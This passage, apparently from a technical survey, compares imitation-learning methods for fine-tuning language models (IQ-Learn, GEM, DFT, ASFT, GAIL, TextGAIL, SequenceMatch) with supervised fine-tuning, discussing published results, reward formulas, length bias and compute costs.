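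This makes the PaLM2 experiments more informative than a comparison at one temperature. On all three tasks, IQ-Learn scored higher than SFT at low temperatures. Low temperatures remove most of the flattening, so a flatter distribution can't explain this result. IQ-Learn must have changed which tokens the model ranks first. At lower levels of accuracy, however, SFT still offered some of the best available trade-offs.

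### Translation scores

The paper prints scores only for WMT22, for a range of penalty weights. Here the model used beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations (four here) instead of committing to one token at a time. The development set is for choosing settings and the test set is for the final score.

| $\lambda$ | Development BLEU | Test BLEU | Test gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
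| 0 (SFT) | 26.92 | 32.34 | – |
| 0.05 | 29.14 | 34.84 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 28.93 | 34.51 | 2.17 |
| 0.3 | 29.07 | 34.79 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 | 2.29 |
| 0.7 | 28.89 | 35.68 | 3.34 |
| 0.9 | 28.89 | 34.35 | 2.01 |
| 1.0 | 28.92 | 33.69 | 1.35 |

Every positive $\lambda$ beats SFT. The test score is highest at $\lambda = 0.7$, but a developer could not know that in advance. Choosing $\lambda$ by development score gives 0.5 and a gain of 2.29 points. The paper's text, however, reports a gain of up to 2.16, which matches a run that also trained on the model's own samples.

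The table has no error bars, but two other runs give a rough idea of the noise. They use model samples but set $\lambda = 0$, which removes the penalty, the only part of the loss that depends on the samples. They are therefore effectively SFT runs, and they scored 32.77 and 32.31. A gain of more than two points is much larger than that 0.46-point difference.

The reason SFT did so badly is less clear. Wulfmeier and colleagues stopped training early on this task because SFT was overfitting, which usually means a model has memorised examples it saw many times. But WMT22 has 285 million examples, and the PaLM2 runs used batches of 16 and took less than a week. Getting through the data once in a week would have required about 29 training steps per second. Unless they trained on a small part of the dataset, SFT probably got worse for some other reason, such as bad translations in the data. In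 that case, the penalty may have helped by making the model fit those translations less closely, though the experiments don't separate this from other explanations.

### Small datasets

Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained the smallest T5 on subsets of GSM8K and XSUM. IQ-Learn still outperformed SFT at every subset size. On the smallest XSUM subsets, SFT overfit and its score fell as training continued, while IQ-Learn's score did not fall.

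They report larger gains for small datasets and for long outputs, and connect this to early mistakes leading to later ones. It's hard to see how offline training could fix that directly, since it uses the same prefixes as SFT.

The loss suggests a simpler explanation. SFT can keep reducing its loss on a memorised token by raising that token's logit. Under IQ-Learn, the penalty ties that logit, through the values of later prefixes, to the zero at the end marker. The model can still become certain of a token by lowering all the other logits, but raising the right one increases the penalty. If this prevents overfitting, a simpler penalty that pulls every prefix's value towards zero, without linking successive prefixes, might work as well. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not report testing such a penalty.

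### Why an entropy bonus is not enough

The control they did run was SFT with an entropy bonus. If IQ-Learn only helps by making the model less certain, a loss that directly rewards uncertainty should do the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s) - \lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where $H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at a demonstrated prefix. It did not do the same. On GSM8K, larger bonuses sharply reduced accuracy. On XSUM, a weight of 0.1 gave the large T5 model such poor results that they fell outside the plot, and on the small subsets the bonus failed to prevent overfitting.

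A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a prefix has one demonstrated next token, with probability $p$. The entropy bonus doesn't distinguish between sensible and absurd alternatives, so at the minimum of the loss every other token has the same probability $\varepsilon$, with

$$\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{\lambda p}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $\lambda = 0.1$, the demonstrated token gets 83% of the probability and random tokens share the other 17%. A 20-token summary would then have about a 3% chance of containing no random token. With $\lambda = 0.05$, random tokens get less than 0.01% in total, so a small change in $\lambda$ can make the bonus either harmless or very harmful. Actual training stops before reaching this minimum, but it moves the model toward it.

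Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, observed the same problem in a much newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. After SFT with an entropy bonus, the model's answer to a question about Atlantis contained stray fragments such as "_calendar" and ".python". They attribute this to the bonus pushing a token's probability up more strongly as it approaches zero, while the likelihood term does not push it down with comparable strength.

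IQ-Learn avoids this because its penalty doesn't reward spreading probability over tokens that no demonstration contains. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead attribute IRL's better results to optimising entropy over whole responses rather than single steps. In either case, the control rules out only one crude way to increase diversity.

### Cheaper changes to the SFT loss

Li and colleagues propose a better method called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), in a paper previously titled *Entropic Distribution Matching in Supervised Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. SFT raises the logit of the demonstrated token and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to its probability. If the demonstration is "I like coffee", SFT also lowers the logit of "tea", which would have been a good continuation too. GEM instead lowers the other logits in proportion to a sharpened distribution $q \propto \pi^{1/\beta}$,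 with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so most of the reduction falls on the model's top guesses and unlikely tokens lose less. At $\beta = 1$, GEM is the same as SFT.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third. SFT pushes the fourth logit down with a gradient of magnitude 0.1. With $\beta = 0.7$, the setting Li and colleagues used, GEM's gradient has magnitude 0.064. GEM needs no model samples and trains nearly as fast as SFT.

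Experiments compared GEM with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training Llama-3.1-8B on about 61,000 chat demonstrations. The two methods were nearly equal when the model gave a single answer. The win rate against GPT-4 in chat was 24.9% for GEM and 24.5% for SFT, and the share of HumanEval programming problems solved was 32.6% for GEM and 32.7% for SFT. GEM did better with repeated sampling. When a reward model picked the best of 32 chat answers, the win rate was 50.4% for GEM and 47.3% for SFT. With 100 attempts at each programming problem, GEM solved 82.5% and SFT 75.5%. On GSM8K, at least one of 16 answers was correct for 91.1% of problems with GEM and 88.8% with SFT.

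This is better evidence of useful diversity than Self-BLEU, because it measures how often the extra variety includes a better answer. However, these repeated-sampling tests used a temperature of 0.6 for both models. According to Li and colleagues' theory, GEM's ideal solution is proportional to the expert's probabilities raised to the power $\beta$, which is what an ideal SFT model gives at a temperature of $1/\beta$, or about 1.4. A fair test would therefore also give SFT its best temperature.

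*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss in nearly the opposite direction. Its method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient, which gives the gradient of $\pi$ instead of $\log\pi$. A demonstrated token with a probability of 0.01 has 1% of its usual influence, so training concentrates on tokens to which the model already gives a fairly high probability. Wu and colleagues see this as correcting a flawed reward, because when they write SFT as reinforcement learning, its implicit reward for matching a demonstration is inversely proportional to the model's probability for that demonstration.

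In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that DFT drifts too far from the pretrained model because it focuses on an ever smaller part of the data. Their version, ASFT, adds a KL penalty on this drift. In the table below, the rows without an ASFT score come from Wu and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhu and colleagues.

| Test | Pretrained model | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
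|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 | – |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 | – |
| Factual questions | 31.24 | 36.62 | 30.14 | – |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B, 100,000 examples | 12.61 | 19.15 | 26.04 | 30.50 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Programming, LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

DFT does very well at maths, but on factual questions and medicine it leaves the model worse than before training. Wu and colleagues attribute the factual result to the weighting, which reinforces the model's existing predictions and makes new facts hard to learn. The programming results also fit this explanation, since DFT raised the HumanEval score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised in code, from 62.2 to 67.7, but lowered the score of the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B from 17.1 to 15.9.

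ASFT repairs most of these failures. The KL penalty isn't enough by itself, since SFT with the same kind of penalty scored 30.95 on the medical test, below the pretrained model. ASFT doesn't always beat DFT. With 30,000 maths examples, DFT scored 27.66 and ASFT 27.18. Differences this small deserve little weight, because Zhu and colleagues give DFT's medical score as 29.19 in one table and 25.97 in another, for what looks like the same experiment. ASFT's main drawback is that it keeps the pretrained model in memory, so it needed 88 GB, compared with 39 GB for SFT. A version that trains only small add-on matrices needed 41 GB and scored 39.45 on the medical test.

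In the yes/no question, these losses lead to different probabilities from the same data. The table below gives the probabilities each loss would converge to with unlimited data, a fully flexible model and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. ASFT is omitted because its result depends on the pretrained model.

| Loss | "Yes" | "No" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| SFT with entropy bonus, weight 0.1 | 63% | 23% | 14% |
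| IQ-Learn, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 71.5% | 28.5% | 0% |
| GEM, $\beta = 0.7$ | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| DFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GEM and IQ-Learn have the same kind of effect here, while DFT drops the minority answer. This matters for DFT's maths scores, which are averages over samples at a temperature of 1. If "yes" is correct, DFT is right every time and SFT only 75% of the time, but SFT would also be right every time if it always picked its most probable token. Some of DFT's lead in maths might therefore disappear at a lower temperature. This objection applies less to ASFT's lead on the medical tests, where the scores are multiple-choice accuracies.

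### The missing comparison

None of these three papers includes IQ-Learn in its main comparisons. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite the GEM paper but don't test GEM. The results can't be compared across papers either, because GEM, DFT and ASFT were tried mostly on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with different data and tests. IQ-Learn has beaten plain SFT and SFT with an entropy bonus, but nobody seems to have shown that it beats a well-designed change to the SFT loss.

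There also appears to be no published replication of the offline IQ-Learn results on larger or newer models. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues build on the theory, but their aim is to recover a reward from an SFT model. The models in the 2024 experiments were small even for that time. A stronger pretrained model might gain less from the penalty, or it might gain more, since the larger T5 models repeated themselves more. To find out, researchers could train one current model on the same demonstrations with each of SFT, IQ-Learn and GEM, tune the temperature separately for each method, and count the problems solved with one attempt and with many.

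## Online adversarial imitation: a discriminator as the reward

The losses compared so far do not train the model to continue its own openings, such as "The sky seems". Online IRL does, but it needs a reward for text that no expert wrote. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) gets that reward from a discriminator trained to tell demonstrations from rollouts. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method for control problems.

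### The training loop

One round of GAIL on a language model goes like this:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The discriminator trains on these rollouts, labelled 0, and on demonstrations, labelled 1.
3. The discriminator scores the rollouts, and a fixed formula turns each score into a reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning step makes high-reward rollouts more probable, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

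Each round needs fresh rollouts because the updated policy writes different text, and the old discriminator may miss its new faults.

Step 4 needs reinforcement learning because tokens are discrete. When a discriminator judges images, its gradient can flow back through the picture and make a pixel slightly darker. A token has no slightly different version, so text methods use a policy gradient:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

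Here $R$ is the reward of the whole response and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch. Since $\nabla\log\pi$ is the gradient that SFT uses, the update amounts to SFT on the model's own text, with each response weighted by how far its reward exceeds the baseline. If "The sky seems green" scores below the baseline, its weight is negative and the update makes it less probable.

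The penalty subtracts $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ from the reward, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Averaged over rollouts, this term is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty discourages the policy from producing strange text that the discriminator misclassifies.

Training this way takes much more memory and time than SFT. When Wulfmeier and colleagues ran GAIL on T5, they trained a policy, a discriminator and a value network, each a full copy of the language model, and also needed the starting model's probabilities to compute the penalty. On the smallest T5, an SFT update took 189 milliseconds. A GAIL update took 451 milliseconds and sampling a batch of responses took another 443, so each step took almost five times as long.

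### What the discriminator learns

Let $D(s,a)$ be the probability, according to the discriminator, that token $a$ at prefix $s$ comes from a demonstration. The GAIL objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Some papers, including *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019), swap the labels, so that $D$ is high on the model's text.

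For a fixed policy, the best $D$ can be found separately for each prefix and token. It maximises $\mu_E\log D + \mu_\pi\log(1-D)$, and setting the derivative $\mu_E/D - \mu_\pi/(1-D)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\mu_E(s,a)}{\mu_E(s,a) + \mu_\pi(s,a)}, \qquad h^*(s,a) = \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \log\frac{\mu_E(s,a)}{\mu_\pi(s,a)}.$$

The quantity $h$ is the discriminator's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. The ideal logit is the log-ratio of the expert's probability to the model's. This also holds for whole responses. If experts answer "The sky is blue" 60% of the time and the model does so 20% of the time, the ideal discriminator assigns that answer a probability of $0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75$ of coming from an expert.

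Substituting $D^*$ into the objective, apart from the entropy term, gives

$$2\,\mathrm{JS}(\mu_E, \mu_\pi) - \log 4,$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. It's zero when the model matches the expert. Without the entropy bonus or KL penalty, ideal GAIL would therefore say "yes" 75% of the time in the earlier yes/no example, just like ideal SFT. Any advantage has to come from the errors a limited model makes or from how a limited discriminator generalises.

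The Jensen-Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ whenever the two distributions don't overlap, whether the rollouts are bad or nearly right. A very accurate discriminator can therefore give a weak policy little indication of how to improve.

### Turning the score into a reward

Under the objective as written, the policy minimises the average of $\log(1-D)$, so its reward is $-\log(1-D)$. Other increasing functions of $D$ also favour text that resembles demonstrations, but the policy trains differently under them. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the reward over four rollouts with discriminator scores of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a plausible batch when the discriminator can distinguish most of the policy's text from demonstrations.

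| Reward | $D=0.01$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.99$ | Range | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 | below 0 | 2.35 |
| $-\log(1-D)$, or $\log(1+e^h)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | above 0 | 0.29 |
| $D$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 to 1 | 0.20 |
| $h$ | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | unlimited | 2.58 |

The two formulas in the second row are the same function because $1+e^h = 1/(1-D)$. Wulfmeier and colleagues define their reward as $\log(1+\exp(\cdot))$ of the discriminator's output to keep it positive. But their printed objective swaps the labels, so the reward only makes sense if the labels are swapped back.

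Using $D$ itself as the reward limits the damage from a single extreme score. With $\log D$, one rollout with $D = 10^{-6}$ gets −13.8 and can dominate a batch. But $\log D$ also distinguishes between bad rollouts, which $D$ barely does. Many implementations subtract the batch mean and divide by the standard deviation, which puts the two rewards on the same scale but doesn't remove this difference. After normalization, the four rollouts get −1.40, −0.42, 0.56 and 1.25 under $\log D$, and −0.74, −0.70, −0.26 and 1.70 under $D$. The policy therefore learns from the whole ranking when the reward is $\log D$, but mostly from the most convincing rollout when it is $D$.

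The logit has the clearest interpretation. With an ideal discriminator that scores whole responses, its average over rollouts is minus the reverse KL divergence, so a policy gradient on $h$ reduces the reverse KL. The penalty towards the starting model then shifts the solution to

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_E(y\mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

If the starting model says "yes" 50% of the time and the experts 75%, the policy settles at 63% with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$. Wulfmeier and colleagues gradually changed the weight to 0.001 over 10,000 steps, and this final value is too small to move the solution noticeably.

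### Why answers become too short or too long

In most robotics tasks, the environment determines when an episode ends, but a language model can end its response at any step by generating the end marker. Otherwise, it continues until it reaches a length limit. If every token earns a reward, the total reward depends on the number of tokens as well as their quality.

Suppose answers are limited to 64 tokens, and the discriminator estimates the probability that each token came from the model rather than a demonstration. It can't distinguish the model's "The sky is blue" from a demonstration, so it assigns 0.5 to each of the answer's five tokens, including the end marker. It assigns 0.95 to an empty answer and 0.9 to every token of a rambling one.

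| Response | Tokens | $D$ per token | Total of $\log D$ | Total of $-\log(1-D)$ | Total of $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | 5 | 0.50 | −3.47 | 3.47 | 0 |
| (ends at once) | 1 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| (rambles to the limit) | 64 | 0.10 | −147.37 | 6.74 | −140.62 |

The per-token reward $\log D$ is always negative, so an empty answer scores higher than a perfect one. Using $-\log(1-D)$ instead favors rambling answers, because even an unconvincing token adds a little reward. Discriminator training eventually lowers the scores of empty or rambling answers, but the policy may have collapsed by then.

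The logit ranks these three answers correctly, but it can also bias answer length. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so the ideal logit at each token is the sum of the log-ratios of all tokens up to that point. If the model is ten times as likely as the expert to write "seems", that choice subtracts 2.3 from the reward of "seems" and of every token after it. After such a mistake, ending the answer early limits the total penalty.

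Wulfmeier and colleagues found that, with positive rewards, T5-large often wrote XSUM summaries of the maximum length, and its ROUGE score fell as the summaries grew. Adding an SFT loss on the demonstrations improved the results considerably. This loss directly trains the model to produce the end marker after a complete summary, and it keeps the rollouts closer to the demonstrations. The extra loss was unnecessary on GSM8K, perhaps because maths solutions end with a recognisable final answer, which would make it easy for a discriminator to spot text that continues past it.

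There are two other ways to remove the bias. One is to keep giving rewards after the end marker until the length limit, treating the finished response as a state that the discriminator also scores, so that every response receives the same number of rewards. The simpler way is to give each response a single score. The discriminator can still give a low score to a response that is too long or too short, but the reward formula itself no longer favours any particular length. However, a single score doesn't show which token lowered it.

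### Text GANs and the temperature objection

Adversarial training of text generators predates the use of GAIL on large language models. It grew out of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which also pair a generator with a discriminator and first succeeded with images. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treated the generator as a policy and trained it by policy gradient. Its discriminator scored only complete sequences, so to assign credit to a single token, *SeqGAN* had the generator complete the sequence several times from that token onwards and averaged the scores. According to *Neural Text Generation* (2018), the reward was the discriminator's output $D$ itself.

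*Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaced the classifier with maximum-entropy IRL. A small network gave each token a reward, and training raised the total reward of real text and lowered that of generated text. The policy maximised this reward plus its own entropy. On image captions, its output scored 0.542 for overlap with real captions (BLEU-5), compared with 0.434 for maximum-likelihood training, the from-scratch equivalent of SFT. A second score measured how well the generated captions covered the real ones, which penalises a generator that repeats a few safe sentences. On this measure, IRL scored 0.609 and maximum-likelihood training scored 0.508.

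These comparisons did not account for sampling temperature. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, pointed out that adversarial training lowers a model's entropy, which improves sample quality but reduces diversity, and that sampling a maximum-likelihood model at a lower temperature does the same. On a synthetic test where lower scores mean better samples, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the method of Shi and colleagues 6.91. A maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 and 5.50 at 0.4.

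A model that repeats one good sentence scores well on quality, so Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and compared quality and diversity together. On news text, maximum likelihood at a temperature of 0.8 had better quality than LeakGAN, a successor of SeqGAN (BLEU-5 of 0.32 against 0.27), and more diversity (Self-BLEU-5 of 0.41 against 0.51, where lower is more diverse). They also built their own GAN from the best published ideas and searched 300 configurations, six times as many as for maximum likelihood. The GAN still did worse than maximum likelihood across the whole temperature range. Its best configurations had very small learning rates and long maximum-likelihood pretraining, so adversarial training had probably changed the pretrained models little.

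This was a strong objection to the GANs of the time, but it isn't conclusive for Shi and colleagues' method, which appears only in the quality comparison. A year later, *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap. Its model did slightly better than maximum likelihood on a measure of global consistency but worse on local consistency.

### TextGAIL

By 2020, researchers could start from pretrained language models. Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters as the policy and RoBERTa, a pretrained text-understanding model of similar size, as the discriminator. They first trained the policy briefly with SFT. The discriminator then compared a demonstration and a rollout for the same prompt, with scores $h_r$ and $h_g$, and the rollout's reward was

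$$p_g = \frac{e^{h_g}}{e^{h_g} + e^{h_r}}.$$

The discriminator learns to prefer the demonstration using the Bradley-Terry formula from RLHF, with the rollout as the rejected answer. Because both texts answer the same prompt, the discriminator doesn't need to score answers to easy and hard prompts on a common scale.

TextGAIL updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change a response's probability. It also mixes demonstrations into the rollouts, initially at 30% of the batch, and gives each a constant reward of 2. A demonstration with a constant positive reward produces a scaled SFT gradient, so mixing in demonstrations is much like adding an SFT loss, as Wulfmeier and colleagues later did.

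The main tests were CommonGEN, where the model writes a sentence containing three given words, and ROCStories, where it writes the last sentence of a short story. The table reports BLEU-2 and Distinct-2 scores for text generated with beam search, averaged over three seeds. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number, so a higher score means more varied text. For the human ratings, both models instead sampled from their more probable tokens at a temperature of 0.8.

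| Measure | SFT | TextGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| CommonGEN, BLEU-2 | 15.74 | 16.21 |
| CommonGEN, Distinct-2 | 8.66 | 10.00 |
| CommonGEN, human preference | 34.6% | 59.6% |
| ROCStories, BLEU-2 | 7.44 | 7.77 |
| ROCStories, Distinct-2 | 41.05 | 46.83 |
| ROCStories, human preference | 23.4% | 60.5% |

The gains in BLEU are small, but human raters clearly preferred TextGAIL (the remaining votes were ties). Wu, Li and Yu also varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1, and TextGAIL kept its advantage on both tasks, which answers the objection from Caccia and colleagues. Without a prompt, raters saw no significant difference on image captions or news sentences, and on the longer news sentences the automatic scores were also about equal. Even those averaged only 27 words, so the results give little evidence about long answers.

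TextGAIL also depends on all of its parts. Training failed when either PPO or the mixed-in demonstrations were removed. BLEU-2 on CommonGEN fell to 13.72 with an ordinary discriminator in place of the paired one, and to 15.14 with a discriminator that had no pretraining, both below SFT. A separate test suggests why pretraining matters. In choosing the sensible ending from two options, the pretrained discriminator was right 79.1% of the time and the one without pretraining 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

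Later methods for reasoning models kept the pretrained discriminator and the warm start, and often replaced PPO's value network with a group-based policy gradient. This samples several responses to each prompt and computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The weight $A_i$ takes the place of $R - b$ in the policy gradient. Adding a constant to every response's reward no longer has any effect, so with one score per response it doesn't matter whether rewards are positive or negative. But the division can also amplify noise. If the discriminator scores two rollouts at 0.0010 and 0.0012, their weights become −1 and +1, as if the difference were large.

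### Why both models need a good start

Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start their T5 runs from an SFT checkpoint so that the rollouts would resemble the demonstrations. If the two are obviously different, the discriminator can separate them by a superficial feature, such as broken formatting, and its score then has little to do with which rollouts are better. The team also found GAIL very hard to stabilise on PaLM2, where their results come from IQ-Learn.

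Hybrid inverse reinforcement learning, a 2024 method from Juntao Ren and colleagues, addresses this by training the policy on demonstrations as well as its own rollouts. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite it to explain that their SFT loss shapes the policy directly and also produces rollouts that are more useful for training the discriminator.

A good policy isn't enough if the discriminator starts from nothing, because the first rewards are then close to random and can undo what SFT achieved. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a mathematical account of this. They bound how far the trained policy falls short of the expert, and two terms of the bound depend on the starting point:

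$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(J_*(\pi_E) - J_*(\pi_1)\big) - \big(J_1(\pi_E) - J_1(\pi_1)\big)\Big]}_{\text{reward error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\eta K}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_1)}_{\text{policy error}}.$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the starting policy, $K$ is the number of training rounds and $\eta$ is the step size. $J_*$ and $J_1$ are the expected totals under the true reward and the initial learned reward. SFT reduces the policy error, which is the SFT loss up to a constant and a scale factor, but it doesn't change a random initial reward. If the expert beats the starting policy by 3 points under the true reward and the two have the same expected total under the initial reward, the reward error is $3/K$.

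The remedy is to start with the reward $r_1(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)$. It follows from the soft-optimality identity used to derive IQ-Learn. With an entropy weight and discount of 1, adding that identity up over a response gives

$$\log\pi_E(y\mid x) = R_*(x,y) - V(x).$$

For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in the expert's log-probability therefore equals the difference in true reward, and SFT already estimates that log-probability.

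Xu and colleagues tested this on eight simulated control tasks. Pretraining the policy alone hardly sped up learning and was unstable on some tasks. Pretraining both the policy and the reward made learning faster and more stable, and matched or beat earlier methods, including the hybrid one.

They did not test language models, and the transfer isn't straightforward. Their full bound grows with the number of possible states, which is enormous for text. The proposed reward also tends to favor shorter answers, because log-probabilities are negative. An entropy bonus of weight 1 cancels this exactly, because with that bonus every language model is already optimal for its own log-probability. Without the bonus, the first updates would concentrate the policy on its most probable answers and reduce diversity.

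If the discriminator is a separate model, a simpler precaution is to train it on rollouts from the SFT checkpoint before the policy's first update. A pretrained discriminator already has useful features, but it still has to learn how this policy's text differs from the demonstrations. Early work by Shi and colleagues is consistent with this. Their reward network started from random weights, and training went best with ten reward updates for every policy update.

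## Adding model samples to a demonstration loss

GAIL learns from rollouts through a discriminator and a policy gradient. Online IQ-Learn, SequenceMatch and self-play fine-tuning instead keep a loss on the demonstrations and add rollouts to it as extra training text. They need no discriminator or policy gradient, which makes them simpler than GAIL, but they still have to sample from the model.

### Online IQ-Learn

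The original IQ-Learn uses samples from the policy to estimate the value of the starting state, which for text the demonstrations can do just as well. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore put the samples elsewhere. They mix a share $\alpha$ of samples, with state-action distribution $\mu_B$, into both sides of the divergence:

$$\min_\pi D_f\big((1-\alpha)\mu_\pi + \alpha\mu_B \,\big\|\, (1-\alpha)\mu_E + \alpha\mu_B\big) - \beta H(\pi).$$

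The two mixtures are equal exactly when $\mu_\pi = \mu_E$, so perfect imitation still minimises the divergence. The plain chi-squared divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to text that no expert writes. But if the samples come from the current model and $\alpha = 0.1$, such text adds only 8.1 times its probability to the divergence between the mixtures.

The derivation then follows the offline one. The reward terms for the samples appear on both sides and cancel, except in the squared term, which leaves

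$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(1-\alpha)\mu_E + \alpha\mu_B}\Big[\big(v(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

with constant factors absorbed into $\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a tenth of the temporal-difference penalty falls on rollouts, while the likelihood term stays entirely on demonstrations. No term directly makes a bad rollout less probable.

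The formula suggests that the rollouts instead pull the probabilities of competing answers closer together. In a dataset with one demonstration per prompt, the data never branch, so the values can be set to remove the whole penalty. A rollout creates a branch. Suppose the demonstration answers "blue", with probability 0.8, and a rollout answers "green", with probability 0.1. The prompt needs a value of 0.22 to remove the penalty on "blue" and 2.30 to remove it on "green". No single value does both, so training can lower the penalty by moving the two probabilities closer together. Here that makes "green" more likely, even though it's wrong. If the model had preferred "green" to begin with, the same penalty would make "green" less likely.

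This should make outputs more varied but not much more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K with the smallest T5, where diversity rose clearly and accuracy barely changed. They did not test the branching explanation. Their own explanation is that a model that can only append tokens can't take back a mistake, and they support it with a toy experiment.

They also published translation scores with and without rollouts. The table gives the run with the best development score for each $\alpha$, and the range of test scores over all positive values of $\lambda$ they tried.

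| $\alpha$ | Best $\lambda$ on development set | Development BLEU | Test BLEU | Range of test BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (offline) | 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 | 33.69–35.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 29.43 | 34.50 | 34.17–34.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 29.46 | 34.54 | 33.99–34.54 |

Rollouts slightly raised the best development score and slightly lowered the matching test score. Both changes are smaller than the noise estimated earlier for this task, so rollouts probably made no difference to translation quality. The scores vary less with $\lambda$ at $\alpha = 0.1$, but these appear to be single runs, and the last row covers only three values of $\lambda$.

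### The price of sampling

Wulfmeier and colleagues timed each part of training on T5. The table adds the sampling time to the update time for the two online methods. Times are in milliseconds, with multiples of the SFT update time in brackets.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Offline IQ-Learn update | 196 (1.0) | 606 (1.4) | 1,355 (1.3) |
| GAIL update | 451 (2.4) | 1,064 (2.5) | 1,410 (1.4) |
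| Sampling one batch | 443 (2.3) | 1,345 (3.2) | 1,823 (1.8) |
| Online IQ-Learn, update and sampling | 639 (3.4) | 1,951 (4.6) | 3,178 (3.1) |
| GAIL, update and sampling | 894 (4.7) | 2,409 (5.7) | 3,233 (3.1) |

Offline IQ-Learn takes little compute. Adding online samples makes each training step a little over three times as long on the two smaller models and 2.3 times as long on T5-XL. Sampling from T5-XL takes so long that a GAIL step is only 2% longer than an online IQ-Learn step, although GAIL needs more memory.

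These ratios are rough. The IRL batches were larger than the SFT batches because they included online samples, so the table probably overstates how long an offline IQ-Learn update takes. T5-XL also used a batch size of 16 where the smaller models used 32, which makes comparisons between columns unreliable. "Sampling" here means generating a full batch of responses. A run with $\alpha = 0.1$ could use fewer, but the time would not fall in proportion because the hardware generates a batch in parallel. A developer with spare machines can also save time, though not computation, by sampling on separate hardware while training continues.

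### SequenceMatch: letting the model delete

If online IQ-Learn gains little because the model can't undo a mistake, an obvious remedy is to let it delete what it wrote. In SequenceMatch, Cundy and Ermon add a backspace token that deletes the previous token. A model that has written "The sky seems" can delete "seems" and continue with "is blue".

Ordinary demonstrations contain no backspaces, so the model can't learn to use them from those demonstrations. Cundy and Ermon create examples by inserting random tokens, each followed by a backspace. A demonstration might become "The sky lamp", then a backspace, then "is blue". After "lamp", the model learns to delete. After "The sky", its target is still "is", so it does not learn to write "lamp". During training, a mask hides deleted tokens from the model's attention, so the model can process the whole sequence in one pass. During generation,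 a backspace only requires discarding the last stored computation.

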